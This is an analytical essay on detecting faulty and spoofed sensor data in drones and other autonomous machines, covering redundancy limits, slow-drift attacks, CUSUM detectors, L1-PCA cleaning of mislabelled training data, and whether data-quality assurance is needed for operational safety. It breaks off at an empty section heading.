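Suppose a drone hovers at 50 metres. Its laser correctly reads 50, but a change in air pressure makes both its barometers read 60. The average of the three readings is 56.7 metres, which is 3.3 metres from each barometer's reading and 6.7 metres from the laser's. A program that flags the reading farthest from the average therefore flags the laser's, the only correct one. If the flight software then ignores the laser and tries to hold 50 metres, the drone descends to 40 metres, where the barometers read 50.

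*VIMU* (2025), which presents a detector for small drones, tests a case in which false readings from two of a drone's three gyroscopes cause its majority vote to discard the working one. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), redundancy checks fail when all the inputs appear consistent.

Adding more sensors of the same type doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same flight about three times in a million. Now suppose a shared cause, such as ice, affects all three on one flight in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The shared cause then accounts for about 97 per cent of the flights on which the majority is wrong. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *MARS* that spare motion sensors are ineffective against deliberate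 disturbances, because an attacker would disturb every unit with the same physical characteristics.

Comparing drones with one another has the same weakness. If forged satellite signals shift the calculated position of every drone in a swarm 40 metres east, the distances between those positions stay the same. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a "structural blind spot" and proposes defending against it with absolute anchors, which are references tied to something outside the swarm.

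*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting forged signals from slight differences in their geometry from drone to drone, which arise because the forger's transmitter is much closer than a satellite. In simulation, the strength of this evidence falls with the square of the transmitter's distance and rises with the fourth power of the swarm's size. A swarm 300 metres across therefore gives about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 metres across, and can detect a transmitter about 11 times as far away. If the swarm is small and the transmitter is distant, there may be too little evidence to detect the forgery.

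### The fewer-than-half theorem

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove how many corrupted sensors a program can tolerate and still recover a machine's true state, such as its height and speed. Their model is:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax<sub>t</sub>

y<sub>t</sub> = Cx<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t, and the matrix A describes how the state changes at each step. The vector y<sub>t</sub> holds the readings of p sensors, and C describes what each sensor measures. The vector e<sub>t</sub> holds the errors, which are zero for good sensors and can take any value for bad ones. Known commands, such as an order to climb, don't change the result.

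Suppose at most q sensors are bad. A program can always recover the state from T rounds of readings if and only if every non-zero difference z between two possible states satisfies:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA<sup>T−1</sup>z)| > 2q

The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at some point during the T rounds. This count must exceed 2q for every pair of different states. Since there are only p sensors, 2q must be less than p, so fewer than half the sensors can be bad.

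When half of a machine's sensors are wrong, a program may be unable to tell which half. For example, if two of a drone's four altimeters read 50 metres and two read 60, the drone may be at 50 metres with the second pair wrong, or at 60 with the first pair wrong. Both explanations involve two bad sensors and fit the readings perfectly, so no program can choose between them from the readings alone.

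To tolerate bad sensors, a machine needs more than half its sensors to be good, but that alone is not sufficient. Suppose a drone has two barometers and three instruments that measure only its climbing speed. With five sensors, it could tolerate at most two bad ones. But tolerating q bad sensors also requires that, for any two possible states, more than 2q sensors give different readings. A drone hovering at 50 metres has the same climbing speed as one hovering at 60, so only the two barometers give different readings. The drone therefore can't tolerate even one bad sensor if it might be a barometer.

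Fawzi and colleagues also prove that for "almost all" pairs of A and C, a program can tolerate any number of bad sensors below half. "Almost all" means that exceptions would essentially never occur if someone picked the numbers in the matrices at random, but engineers don't pick them that way. This drone is an exception because the speed instruments' entries for height are exactly zero. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the number of tolerable bad sensors stops rising once the number of rounds equals the number of quantities in the state.

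The theorem describes what a program can guarantee against the worst possible errors. If five altimeters read 50, 50, 60, 73 and 91, the most plausible height is 50, even though three of them would then be wrong, because those three disagree with one another. Independent faults often produce wrong readings that differ like this, but a shared cause or an attacker can make them agree.

As with the 737 MAX, it takes fewer good sensors to notice a problem than to identify which sensor is bad. A false height causes no conflict only if every sensor that could contradict it is also wrong.

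The best possible method finds the smallest set of bad sensors that would explain the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the sum of the sizes of the errors, again using the L1 norm. With three identical altimeters, it chooses the median reading. It can tolerate fewer bad sensors than the best method, and its answer depends on the units the sensors use. Suppose two altimeters correctly read 50 metres, while a third reports in centimetres and wrongly reads 6,000. Accepting 60 metres gives a total error of 20, but accepting 50 metres gives 1,000, so the faster method chooses 60. The best method would correctly choose 50, because that requires only one bad sensor.

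The proof assumes a linear machine, noise-free sensors and a fixed set of bad sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify the last assumption by arguing that an attacker usually needs much longer to take over a sensor than a program needs to estimate the state. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers the same problem with noisy sensors. Noise makes recovery less exact but doesn't remove the limit of one half.

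### An error that grows slowly

A slow error can go undetected even if only one sensor is wrong. Suppose a drone's filter predicts the drone's motion perfectly, so the only error comes from the satellite receiver. At each step, the filter moves its position estimate one tenth of the way towards the position the receiver reports. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 3 metres.

The receiver's error starts at zero and grows by g metres per step. Each correction removes a tenth of the difference d, and the growing error then adds g:

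d<sub>k+1</sub> = 0.9d<sub>k</sub> + g

The difference rises until the two effects balance at d = 10g. If the error grows by less than 0.3 metres per step, the difference never reaches 3 metres and the alarm never sounds, even though the error in the estimate keeps growing without limit.

| Growth per step | Difference settles at | Alarm | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 m | Never | 9.1 m after 100 steps |
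| 0.2 m | 2 m | Never | 18.2 m after 100 steps |
| 0.5 m | Would settle at 5 m | Step 9 | 1.4 m just before the alarm |

At ten steps a second, an error growing by 0.2 metres per step puts the estimate 18 metres off within ten seconds. A sudden jump of the same size would trigger the alarm immediately. An error growing by 0.5 metres per step shifts the estimate much less because the program detects it.

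*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) observes that residual-based detectors respond well to abrupt errors but miss a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the state estimate. The example is a worse case because the drift affects the estimate from the first step and never triggers the alarm.

### Adding up small differences

A program can detect slower errors by adding up the differences. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use a cumulative sum, often called CUSUM:

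S<sub>k+1</sub> = max(0, S<sub>k</sub> + |r<sub>k</sub>| − b)

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the difference at step k, and b is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero in normal operation. The program raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ.

With an allowance of 1 metre and a limit of 10, the program detects the error growing by 0.2 metres per step after 25 steps, when the estimate is about 3 metres off. But if the error grows by less than 0.1 metres per step, the difference never exceeds the allowance and the sum stays at zero. Adding up the differences therefore lowers the growth rate below which an error goes undetected from 0.3 to 0.1 metres per step.

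Lowering the allowance would reduce that rate further, but sensor noise limits how low it can go. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 metre, their absolute values average 0.8 metres even when nothing is wrong. With an allowance of 0.7, the sum would rise by about 0.1 per step on good data, and the program would raise a false alarm roughly every 100 steps, or every ten seconds. The allowance therefore has to be larger than the usual noise, and an error that stays within this margin can go undetected indefinitely.

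In a simulation by Quinonez and colleagues, a sudden rise in wind speed caused false alarms. They found that the program could avoid them if it also received data from a wind sensor. Without one, an operator would have to accept the false alarms or raise the limit, which would also let larger errors go undetected.

An independent reference works better because the bad readings do not affect it. Suppose a camera determines the drone's position by recognising landmarks, and the program compares the receiver's position directly with the camera's, again with a limit of 3 metres. An error that grows by 0.2 metres per step now triggers the alarm at step 16. An error that grows by 0.01 metres per step takes about 300 steps to trigger it, but is no larger by then, because the limit applies to the total error instead of its rate of growth.

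The independent reference also has errors. If the camera misidentifies a building, the program raises a false alarm about a working receiver. If each check raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of readings, the two together can raise false alarms on up to 0.2 per cent.

### A reference built from bad data

Bad data can also corrupt a reference before the flight begins. An engineer might set an alarm limit from the differences between two altimeters on earlier flights. If the normal differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, a limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 3 metres. But if one altimeter reads 10 metres too high in 10 per cent of the recordings and nobody notices, the mean rises to 1 metre, the standard deviation to about 3.2 metres, and the limit to about 10.5 metres. If the same fault returns, about two thirds of the bad readings will not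 trigger the alarm.

Robust statistics would largely solve this problem. If the engineer replaced the mean with the median and calculated the spread from the readings' median distance to it, the limit would be about 3.6 metres. But if most of the recordings contain the error, as with a barometer that was badly calibrated from the start, only an outside measurement can reveal it.

A reference that updates itself during the flight, like the filter in the slow-error example, can become corrupted even if it was correct at take-off. *VIMU* describes a related problem with late alarms. Motion sensors produce hundreds of readings a second, so if an alarm comes several hundred milliseconds late, the bad readings may already have distorted the reference needed to detect them.

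To protect its reference, *VIMU* holds readings for a short time before using them to update it. If an alarm sounds during that time, the program discards the stored readings. The delay makes the reference slightly less accurate, which causes somewhat more false alarms. It also protects the reference only if the alarm comes before the program releases the readings, so an error that never triggers an alarm can still affect the reference.

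### Tests with false sensor readings

Much of the recent work on drones builds on control invariants, a method from 2018. It predicts a vehicle's motion with linear equations and raises an alarm if the sum of the prediction errors over a fixed time window is too large. Quinonez and colleagues replaced the fixed window with a cumulative sum and the linear equations with nonlinear ones, which describe a drone's turns and tilts more accurately. They tested both methods in a simulator and installed their own on a real drone and a model car.

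For the drone, the new method detected nearly all the false gyroscope readings with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the older method at a similar detection rate. In one test with a false satellite position, the new method raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. When the researchers shifted the lane position reported by the car's camera by half a metre, the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. These were mostly abrupt errors, which are the easiest kind for such a method to find.

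Meng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the value of an independent reference. They fitted a drone with sensors that measure the speed of its rotors. A program can use rotor speeds to calculate the forces on the drone, and combine these with position and heading to estimate how the drone is tilting and turning. It then compares this estimate with the readings from the gyroscope and accelerometer. In simulation, the researchers added a false oscillation to every axis of both sensors and compared three detectors at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent:

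| Detector | Reference | Detection rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Standard filter | 79.2% | 1.51 s |
| Cumulative sum | Standard filter | 93.7% | 0.63 s |
| Cumulative sum | Rotor speeds, position and heading | 99.8% | 0.02 s |

The last two detectors both use a cumulative sum, so the improvement between them probably comes mainly from the reference. The delay matters because these disturbances can quickly bring a drone down. In simulated hovering, drones using three earlier recovery methods stayed in the air for 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on average after a disturbance began. A warning after 1.5 seconds could leave almost no time to react.

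On a real drone, average detection delays for four kinds of disturbance ranged from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds, with ten trials of each. After an alarm, the flight software stopped using the motion sensors and relied on the rotor speeds instead. During one hovering test with false motion data, the drone strayed at most 27 centimetres from its target, compared with 5 centimetres in normal flight. With a fan blowing at about 3 metres per second, it strayed up to 47 centimetres.

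These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The disturbances were strong. The method also relies on the drone's position being correct, and the indoor tests took that position from a motion-capture system, which an attack on satellite signals could not affect. The 1 per cent false alarm rate comes from simulation and seems to apply to individual readings. At 250 readings a second, that would average 2.5 false alarms a second, so an operator would need a much stricter setting.

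*VIMU* compares several detectors, including the one by Quinonez and colleagues, using 50 flights for each type of false data. All the detectors caught every false gyroscope reading once the error reached 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second. Errors of 0.04 to 0.06 radians per second were harder to detect but can still make a drone lose control within a few hundred milliseconds. *VIMU*'s own detector caught most of these smaller errors and usually did better than the others.

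Forged satellite data took longer to detect. The alarm came within a second when the false position was a constant offset. When the forgery changed both position and velocity to pull a hovering drone off its spot, the three best detectors caught every case but needed seven to nine seconds. Two older methods with linear models had areas under the ROC curve below 0.15, far worse than guessing would normally give. This is probably because *VIMU* counted an alarm on satellite data as a success only if it came within 20 seconds.

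Quinonez and colleagues, Meng and colleagues and *VIMU* all inserted the false readings through software instead of disturbing the sensors physically. This is safer and makes it easy to repeat a test with errors of different sizes, but the results depend on how closely the inserted readings resemble those that a real disturbance would produce.

### Harm possible below the alarm limit

A detector can be useful even if it misses some manipulations. Without one, a forger could move a drone's estimated position by a kilometre at once. A detector forces the forger either to accept a small effect or to work slowly, which gives the operator more time to notice.

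In the filter example, the estimate moves by a tenth of the difference at each step, so its total error is a tenth of the sum of the differences. Limiting the differences therefore limits the error. The table shows the largest error each check allows without an alarm, assuming no noise and ten steps a second.

| Check | After 10 seconds | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3 m on each difference | 30 m | 1,800 m |
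| Cumulative sum, allowance 1 m, limit 10 | 11 m | 601 m |
| Limit of 3 m from an independent position | 3 m | 3 m |

The cumulative sum reduces the possible harm by almost two thirds, but the remaining harm is still enormous on a long flight. Only the independent position puts a fixed limit on the error. The reply is therefore strong for a drone that spends a few seconds near a forger, but much weaker for one that relies on the false signal throughout a long flight.

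*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) tested hidden manipulation on simulated vehicles and on a real drone and rover. The manipulation could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin, but detectors based on models of the vehicles' control systems failed to detect it.

An ROC curve can't measure the harm from this kind of manipulation, because by definition the detector never catches it. Quinonez and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works, and measure the greatest deviation the attacker could cause in 35 seconds without raising an alarm. They plot this deviation against the average time between false alarms. The pairing is sensible because an engineer can always reduce the possible harm by making the detector more sensitive, and the plot shows how much more frequent false alarms would become.

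On this measure, the nonlinear method allowed much smaller deviations than the older linear one. In a test with a false height signal lasting 20 seconds, the drone crashed under the linear method, but under the nonlinear method its height changed slowly and recovered when the signal ended. *VIMU* reports that its detector allowed smaller hidden errors in satellite and gyroscope data than the earlier detectors it tested.

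Quinonez and colleagues argue that a detector is secure if the machine can survive the worst manipulation that the detector misses. This is a better standard than a high detection rate, but a test can show that a detector meets it only under the conditions tested. A drone that survives a 35-second test might not survive for ten minutes. Their method also needs at least one combination of sensors and actuators that can reveal the false data, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator.

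The standard also depends on the surroundings. An undetected error of 3 metres is harmless above an open field but could cause a crash beside a building. The drone should therefore stay farther from obstacles than the largest error that could go undetected, with an extra margin for wind and braking.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a way to reduce the harm without first deciding which sensor is right. Its program uses past readings to work out which states are plausible, then keeps the drone's actions safe. In the example with two barometers reading 60 metres and a laser reading 50, such a program could treat both heights as possible. Above 45-metre trees, it would allow a descent of less than 5 metres, because the laser might be the only working sensor. In hardware tests, the filter kept a drone safe under a sensor attack that made it behave unsafely without the filter. This protection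 works only if the true state is among those the program considers plausible, so it too requires at least some uncorrupted evidence.

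## Screening the data a machine learns from

Conformity scores can also screen training data before anyone uses the machine, which was the first aim of ACE's Air Force grant. For example, a drone might learn to recognise safe landing sites from pictures that people have labelled "clear" or "blocked". A bad reading in flight may affect only a few decisions, but a wrong label can affect every landing the drone attempts. Florida Atlantic University notes on its ACE page that bad measurements in training data can also add branches to a decision tree, a classifier built from a series of yes-or-no questions, and make the choice of features less accurate.

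### How one wrong label moves a boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) is especially sensitive to wrong labels. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, so only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies.

Suppose an engineer measures the vibration of six drones. The three healthy ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the three with damaged propellers score 7, 8 and 9. The SVM puts the boundary halfway between 3 and 7, at 5. If someone labels the healthy drone that scored 3 as damaged, the boundary moves to 2.5, and the SVM will classify other healthy drones that score 3 or 4 as damaged. Most practical SVMs tolerate some training examples on the wrong side of the boundary, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

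### A cut-off from two straight lines

Shukla, Pados and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dataset Curation by L1-Norm Principal-Component Analysis for Support Vector Machines*, describe a way to remove suspect examples before training. It handles one class at a time:

1. Fit an L1-PCA subspace with K dimensions to all the examples that carry the same label.
2. Measure each example's distance from the subspace by adding up the absolute values of the entries in its residual.
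3. Rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1, and sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Pick a position in the sorted list as the break. Fit one straight line to the distances up to the break and another to those from the break onwards, and add up the absolute errors of both lines. Try every position from the second to the second-last, and keep the one with the smallest total error.
5. Repeat this for each K, and keep the K that gives the sharpest angle between the two lines.
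6. Remove the examples beyond the break.

The method uses the given class labels and is "unsupervised" only in that no one has to mark which ones are wrong. Its score is a residual, so it avoids the problem with projection length that affects the tensor scores.

Suppose ten examples have the sorted distances 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.57 and 1. The first eight lie on one straight line and the last three on another, so the break is at the eighth example and the threshold is 0.14. Shukla and colleagues describe the final step in two ways. One removes every example with a distance above the threshold, here the last two. The other also removes the example at the break, even though it fits the first line perfectly.

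The angle in step 5 depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In this example the lines meet at about 22 degrees. A class of 1,000 examples with a curve of the same shape would give only about 0.2 degrees, because each step along the list would be a hundredth as large a share of the whole. For a class of 299 breast-cancer cases, the published formula could give at most about two degrees, but Shukla and colleagues report 43 degrees, so their program must rescale the positions as well. An engineer who follows the formula literally could get a different K and so remove different examples.

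### Results with swapped labels

Shukla and colleagues trained SVMs on the original data and on the cleaned data, and averaged the results over ten random divisions into training and test sets. To simulate labelling errors, they changed a random share of the training labels in each class.

| Data | Labels changed | Class | Correct before cleaning | Correct after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | Sevens | 0.97 | 0.98 |
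| Handwritten digits | 20% | Sevens | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | 20% | Ones | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Wines from three grape varieties | 10% | First | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | | Second | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | | Third | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Breast-cell samples | None | Malignant | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The digit test used about 13,000 images of ones and sevens. Cleaning recovered most of the lost accuracy for sevens but very little for ones, which suggests that it removed many of the sevens labelled "one" but left many of the ones labelled "seven". A possible reason is that ones usually have less ink than sevens. An image with few bright pixels is close to the origin, so it can't be far from any subspace through the origin, just as a bad altimeter sample near the origin can have a small residual.

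Some of the other gains are based on only a few examples. In an illustration using Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, with 25 per cent of the labels wrong, the error rate fell from 7.55 to 1.89 per cent, which matches a drop from four errors to one among 53 test flowers.

Direct evidence that the L1 norm matters is also limited. In one example with four mislabelled irises, the method removed all four, while the same procedure with ordinary PCA failed. *Quantum Annealing for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reports that L1-PCA reconstructed breast-cancer data better than ordinary PCA when 20 per cent of the training data was mislabelled, but that experiment didn't remove any examples.

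### Comparison with six other methods

Shukla and colleagues also compared their method with two that clean the data and four SVMs designed to tolerate wrong labels. They used seven small public datasets, covering wine, irises, penguins, breast cancer, diabetes, brain tumours and heart disease, and changed between 0 and 25 per cent of the labels. Their method had the lowest error in almost every test, and its error changed little as the share of wrong labels grew. Two of the SVMs were competitive on the brain-tumour data. Their method was also the fastest on every dataset except diabetes.

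This is good evidence that the whole procedure works on random label errors, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. The six methods it was compared with didn't include the same procedure with ordinary PCA, or one that removed the same number of examples by another rule. The number removed can greatly affect the results. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned image-cleaning method that seemed much better than the original, but most of the advantage disappeared when both versions removed the same number of images.

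Real labelling errors are also harder to find than random ones, because people tend to confuse things that look alike. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers check the diagnoses attached to 16,577 skin images, and judged about 32 per cent of the diagnoses wrong. Three detectors of label errors had areas under the ROC curve of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.58 on these images, where guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark didn't include the L1 method, which might do better, but testing it on randomly changed labels can't show whether it would.

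### Plankton images and radio signals

The same group had earlier used its tensor scores to clean training data for neural networks. In *Autonomous Plankton Classification from Reconstructed Holographic Imagery by L1-PCA-assisted Convolutional Neural Networks*, Varma, Nyman and colleagues (2020) worked with 4,278 images from an underwater holographic camera. Experts had sorted the images into four classes: three kinds of diatom (a single-celled alga) and copepods (tiny crustaceans). The researchers set aside a fifth of the images for testing and replaced a quarter of each training class with wrong ones. The wrong images came from the other three classes in one experiment and showed background scenery or other species in another.

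For each class, the program stacked the images into a tensor, scored every pixel, and averaged the scores within each image. In this version a high score means a bad fit, as with ACE's alert value, so the program removed the images whose average was above a preset cut-off. The table shows the result of the first experiment, assuming that a quarter of the images in each class were wrong.

| Class | Training images | Wrong images | Images removed |
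|---|---|---|---|
| *Chaetoceros debilis* | 724 | 181 | 177 |
| Thin diatom chain | 967 | 242 | 226 |
| *Ditylum brightwelli* | 1,090 | 273 | 229 |
| Copepods | 636 | 159 | 195 |

(The paper gives 741 diatom chains before cleaning and 967 after, but cleaning can't add images, so the two numbers must be the wrong way round.)

The program removed more copepod images than there were wrong ones, so at least 36 of the removed images were genuine. It also left at least 43 wrong images among the *Ditylum*. The copepods were the smallest class and lost the largest share of their images. Varma and colleagues trained a small neural network ten times on each version of the data and report that cleaning clearly reduced its errors in both experiments. They give tables of which classes the network confused, but no overall accuracy.

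*Unsupervised Training Dataset Curation for Deep-Neural-Net RF Signal Classification* (Sklivanitis, Sanchez Viloria and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer numbers for a similar experiment with 11 types of radio signal. With a quarter of the labels wrong, one network's accuracy on strong signals fell from 84 to 71 per cent, and cleaning the training data raised it to 80. A second network's accuracy fell from 90 to 83 per cent, and cleaning raised it by only one point.

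The program discarded the 20 per cent of examples that fitted worst. The researchers chose that share because it gave the best classification results of the shares they tried. An operator could copy this only with trusted labels to measure the results against. Varma and colleagues don't explain how they chose their cut-off, which removed 827 images in all, close to the number that were wrong (about 855). The two-line rule is an advance because it sets the cut-off without trusted labels.

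### What the rule removes from clean data

The two-line rule cannot produce the result that a class contains no errors. The latest possible break is at the second-last example, so if the program removes the break and everything after it, every class loses at least two examples. Under the other wording, the program usually removes one fewer.

The loss can be much larger. In the paper's breast-cancer illustration, the break falls at position 260 of 299 benign cases, so the rule removes about 40, or 13 per cent. No one had changed any labels in that dataset, and Shukla and colleagues say it has no known label faults. In principle nothing limits the loss. If ten distances were evenly spaced, every break would fit perfectly, and a program that used the first break would delete at least eight of the ten examples.

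Cleaning nevertheless improved the detection of malignant samples from 0.96 to 0.98, while the false alarm rate stayed at 0.04. Pados, quoted by Galoustian, thinks such gains suggest that hidden label errors may be more common than people thought. That is possible, but an SVM can also improve when correctly labelled examples are removed. Kuo and Banzhaf (2004) removed examples that standard classifiers got wrong, whether or not the labels were wrong, and found that SVMs then did better on new data and needed fewer support vectors. A simpler boundary may work better for typical cases even if it misclassifies some true exceptions. A pathologist could distinguish the two explanations by re-examining the 40 cases, but Shukla and colleagues report no such check.

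Pados's explanation would also weaken the evidence for the improvement. The test cases come from the same dataset as the training cases, so if the training labels contain hidden errors, the test labels probably do too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller show in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that such errors can change which model looks best. On a large image benchmark with corrected labels, a smaller network outperformed a larger one when the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by only 6 per cent.

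### Rare but correct examples

A cleaning program that removes data unlike the rest will tend to remove the rare cases a machine most needs to learn. In the landing example, most pictures labelled "clear" might show grass or concrete in daylight, while a few show a clear site covered in snow. The snowy pictures have large residuals because they are unlike the others, and the program can't tell them from mislabelled pictures, so it could remove them all.

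Chen and colleagues measured how often their own cleaner, which doesn't use L1-PCA, makes this kind of mistake. With 5 per cent of the images corrupted, about two thirds of the images removed by one version were clean. Clean images that were hard to learn accounted for most of these mistakes when corruption was at 5 or 10 per cent, and for almost none at 40 per cent. The exact shares depend on the definition of "hard", but the pattern suggests that the risk to rare examples is greatest when little of the data is corrupted.

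The main reply is that accuracy on the test sets did not fall. In the experiments by Shukla and colleagues it usually rose, even when no one had changed any labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, explain that imperfect cleaning can still help because a wrong label often does more harm than an extra example does good. This is a strong argument for cleaning a large dataset with many similar examples, where losing a few correct ones does little harm.

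Removing suspect examples doesn't always help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested several ways of removing them from a set of 870,514 apps, and none improved the model. Removing one large group of suspects lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.023, which the paper attributes partly to the loss of useful information in those examples.

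Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on rare cases falls sharply. Suppose 1 per cent of landing sites are snowy. Before the data is cleaned, the drone classifies 96 per cent of ordinary sites and 90 per cent of snowy ones correctly. Afterwards, it classifies 97 per cent of ordinary sites correctly but only 40 per cent of snowy ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 95.9 to 96.4 per cent, even though its error rate on snowy sites is six times as high. Reporting each class separately, as Shukla and colleagues do, would not reveal this if snowy and ordinary sites share the label "clear". The engineer would have to test the snowy sites separately, using enough pictures to measure the difference.

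Correcting labels avoids much of this loss. In one example from the medical-imaging paper *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a network fine-tuned on corrected data made 33.8 per cent fewer errors on the test set. ACE's plan to send non-conforming readings to an analyst would work equally well for training data. A person could check each landing picture the program flags, correct the label if it is wrong, and keep the pictures that show snow.

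## Is data-quality assurance a precondition for operational assurance?

Florida Atlantic University claims that no one can have justified confidence in an autonomous machine's behaviour without justified confidence in its data. It gives no argument for this, but a reasonable reconstruction has four steps:

1. A machine's actions depend on its data.
2. Some bad data lead to unacceptable actions.
3. Confidence in the machine's actions therefore requires confidence that such data are absent, detected or tolerated.
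4. So someone has to assure the quality of the data.

The argument's weak point is the word "tolerated", because a machine that tolerates bad data can behave acceptably despite them. The conclusion doesn't follow unless tolerance somehow counts as data quality.

### Where the premises hold

An autonomous machine's actions depend on its data, but most machines also collect data that no decision uses. A drone may record the temperature of its motors only for the maintenance staff. The data a machine uses can also change during a flight. Ingenuity, for example, stopped using its camera images for the last part of its descent. The dependence of actions on data therefore justifies, at most, assuring the data that a particular action uses at a particular time.

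The 737 MAX accidents show that bad data can lead to unacceptable actions, but this isn't true of every machine. Suppose a drone inspects a mast while tied to a 20-metre rope in an empty, fenced field. False data may make it hit the mast or the ground, but can't make it reach people. If the owner accepts the risk of damage to the drone and the mast, no error in the data can lead to an unacceptable action.

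The third step is almost true by definition, because harmful data will cause harm unless they are absent, detected or tolerated. "Absent" has to mean "rare enough" here, since any sensor can fail.

An operator can also gain confidence from a machine's record without examining its data, though a new type of machine has no record. If a fleet has flown three million hours without an accident, the accident rate is below one per million hours with 95 per cent confidence, assuming that the rate is constant. Any data errors in that time were rare or harmless. But a record built up before satellite spoofing became common is little evidence of how the fleet would cope with spoofing now. The record is a good guide only if future data errors resemble past ones, which is an assumption about data quality.

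### Assuring a machine whose data are poor

The most serious objection is that engineers routinely use redundancy, robust control and safe fallbacks to assure machines whose data they know to be unreliable.

Redundant sensors can give a reliable result even if each one is unreliable. In their template safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the example of five independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of objects. A program that follows the majority detects 99.1 per cent.

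Robust control keeps a machine safe despite any error up to a stated size. Suppose a drone tries to hover at a fixed point. Its true displacement from the point is x, and its position reading is wrong by w, which can change at every step but is never larger than W. At each step, the flight software corrects a tenth of the displacement it measures:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − 0.1(x<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>) = 0.9x<sub>t</sub> − 0.1w<sub>t</sub>

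If the drone starts within W of the point, it stays within W, because the new displacement is at most 0.9W + 0.1W. With W at 3 metres, the drone never strays more than 3 metres, even if an attacker chooses every error. Wind that pushes it by up to 0.05 metres per step adds at most half a metre. An operator who keeps the drone 5 metres from the nearest building therefore needs no fault detector. (This simple model ignores the drone's momentum, which a real design would have to include.)

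A safe fallback is a simple behaviour that takes over when the normal one becomes risky. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that predicts where a drone is heading. If a controller trained on data is likely to take the drone into a forbidden area, the monitor can switch to a safer controller.

### These methods still need limits on errors

The usual reply is that all three methods rely on a known limit on data errors, and that justifying the limit is a form of data-quality assurance. In the hovering example, the guarantee holds only if the value of W is correct. If a forged satellite signal is wrong by 40 metres, the drone can drift 40 metres. The engineer has to either justify the 3-metre limit by testing the sensor or add a detector that rejects larger errors, in which case the guarantee depends on the detector.

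Redundancy works only if there is a limit on how many sensors are wrong at once, however large their errors. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence that the sensors fail independently, or at least for limits on how strongly their failures are linked. They expect rain to cause errors that differ between sensors, which makes the errors easier to notice, whereas all the sensors may miss a kind of object absent from their training data. If 2 per cent of objects are of such a kind and every sensor misses them, the majority of five sensors misses about 2.8 per cent of all objects instead of 0.9 per cent.

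A fallback needs a reliable signal to trigger it and usually some data to carry it out. A drone that lands itself, for example, needs to know its height. The fallback is still useful because the engineer may have to assure only the height sensor and the trigger, instead of every camera and receiver on board.

The reply fails for the drone on the rope, because the rope limits the harm however wrong the data are. The university's claim is therefore not true of every autonomous machine. The exception is narrow, though, because most drones and cars can't work on a rope. Even for this drone, the rope provides confidence that it won't hurt anyone, but not that it will complete the inspection.

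For other machines, the answer depends on what "data-quality assurance" means. If it means confidence that the readings are accurate, it is not a precondition, because the hovering drone is safe with readings that are 3 metres off. If it means confidence that the data are fit for the decisions that depend on them, it is a precondition for almost every machine that could do harm, and data can be fit despite errors the machine can tolerate. The second meaning is more sensible, but it demands much less. It requires a justified limit on the errors that matter, which an engineer may be able to establish without a conformity score or any other detector.

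### Why good data are not enough

Even if data-quality assurance is necessary, it isn't sufficient. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and its lidar correctly measures the distance to a stationary lorry. The brakes can decelerate the car at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The software starts braking at 25 metres, but its designers forgot that the brakes take a second to respond, during which the car covers 15 metres. The car hits the lorry at about 11 metres per second, even though every reading is correct.

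A good conformity score does not guarantee good data, because wrong readings can agree with one another. The score also does not reflect how the machine will use the data. A satellite position that is 4 metres off is good enough for crossing a field but not for landing on a platform 2 metres wide, yet its conformity score may be the same in both cases. Before using the score as evidence, an engineer has to work out how large an error is possible at a given score and how much error each manoeuvre can tolerate.

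### A review of 27 studies

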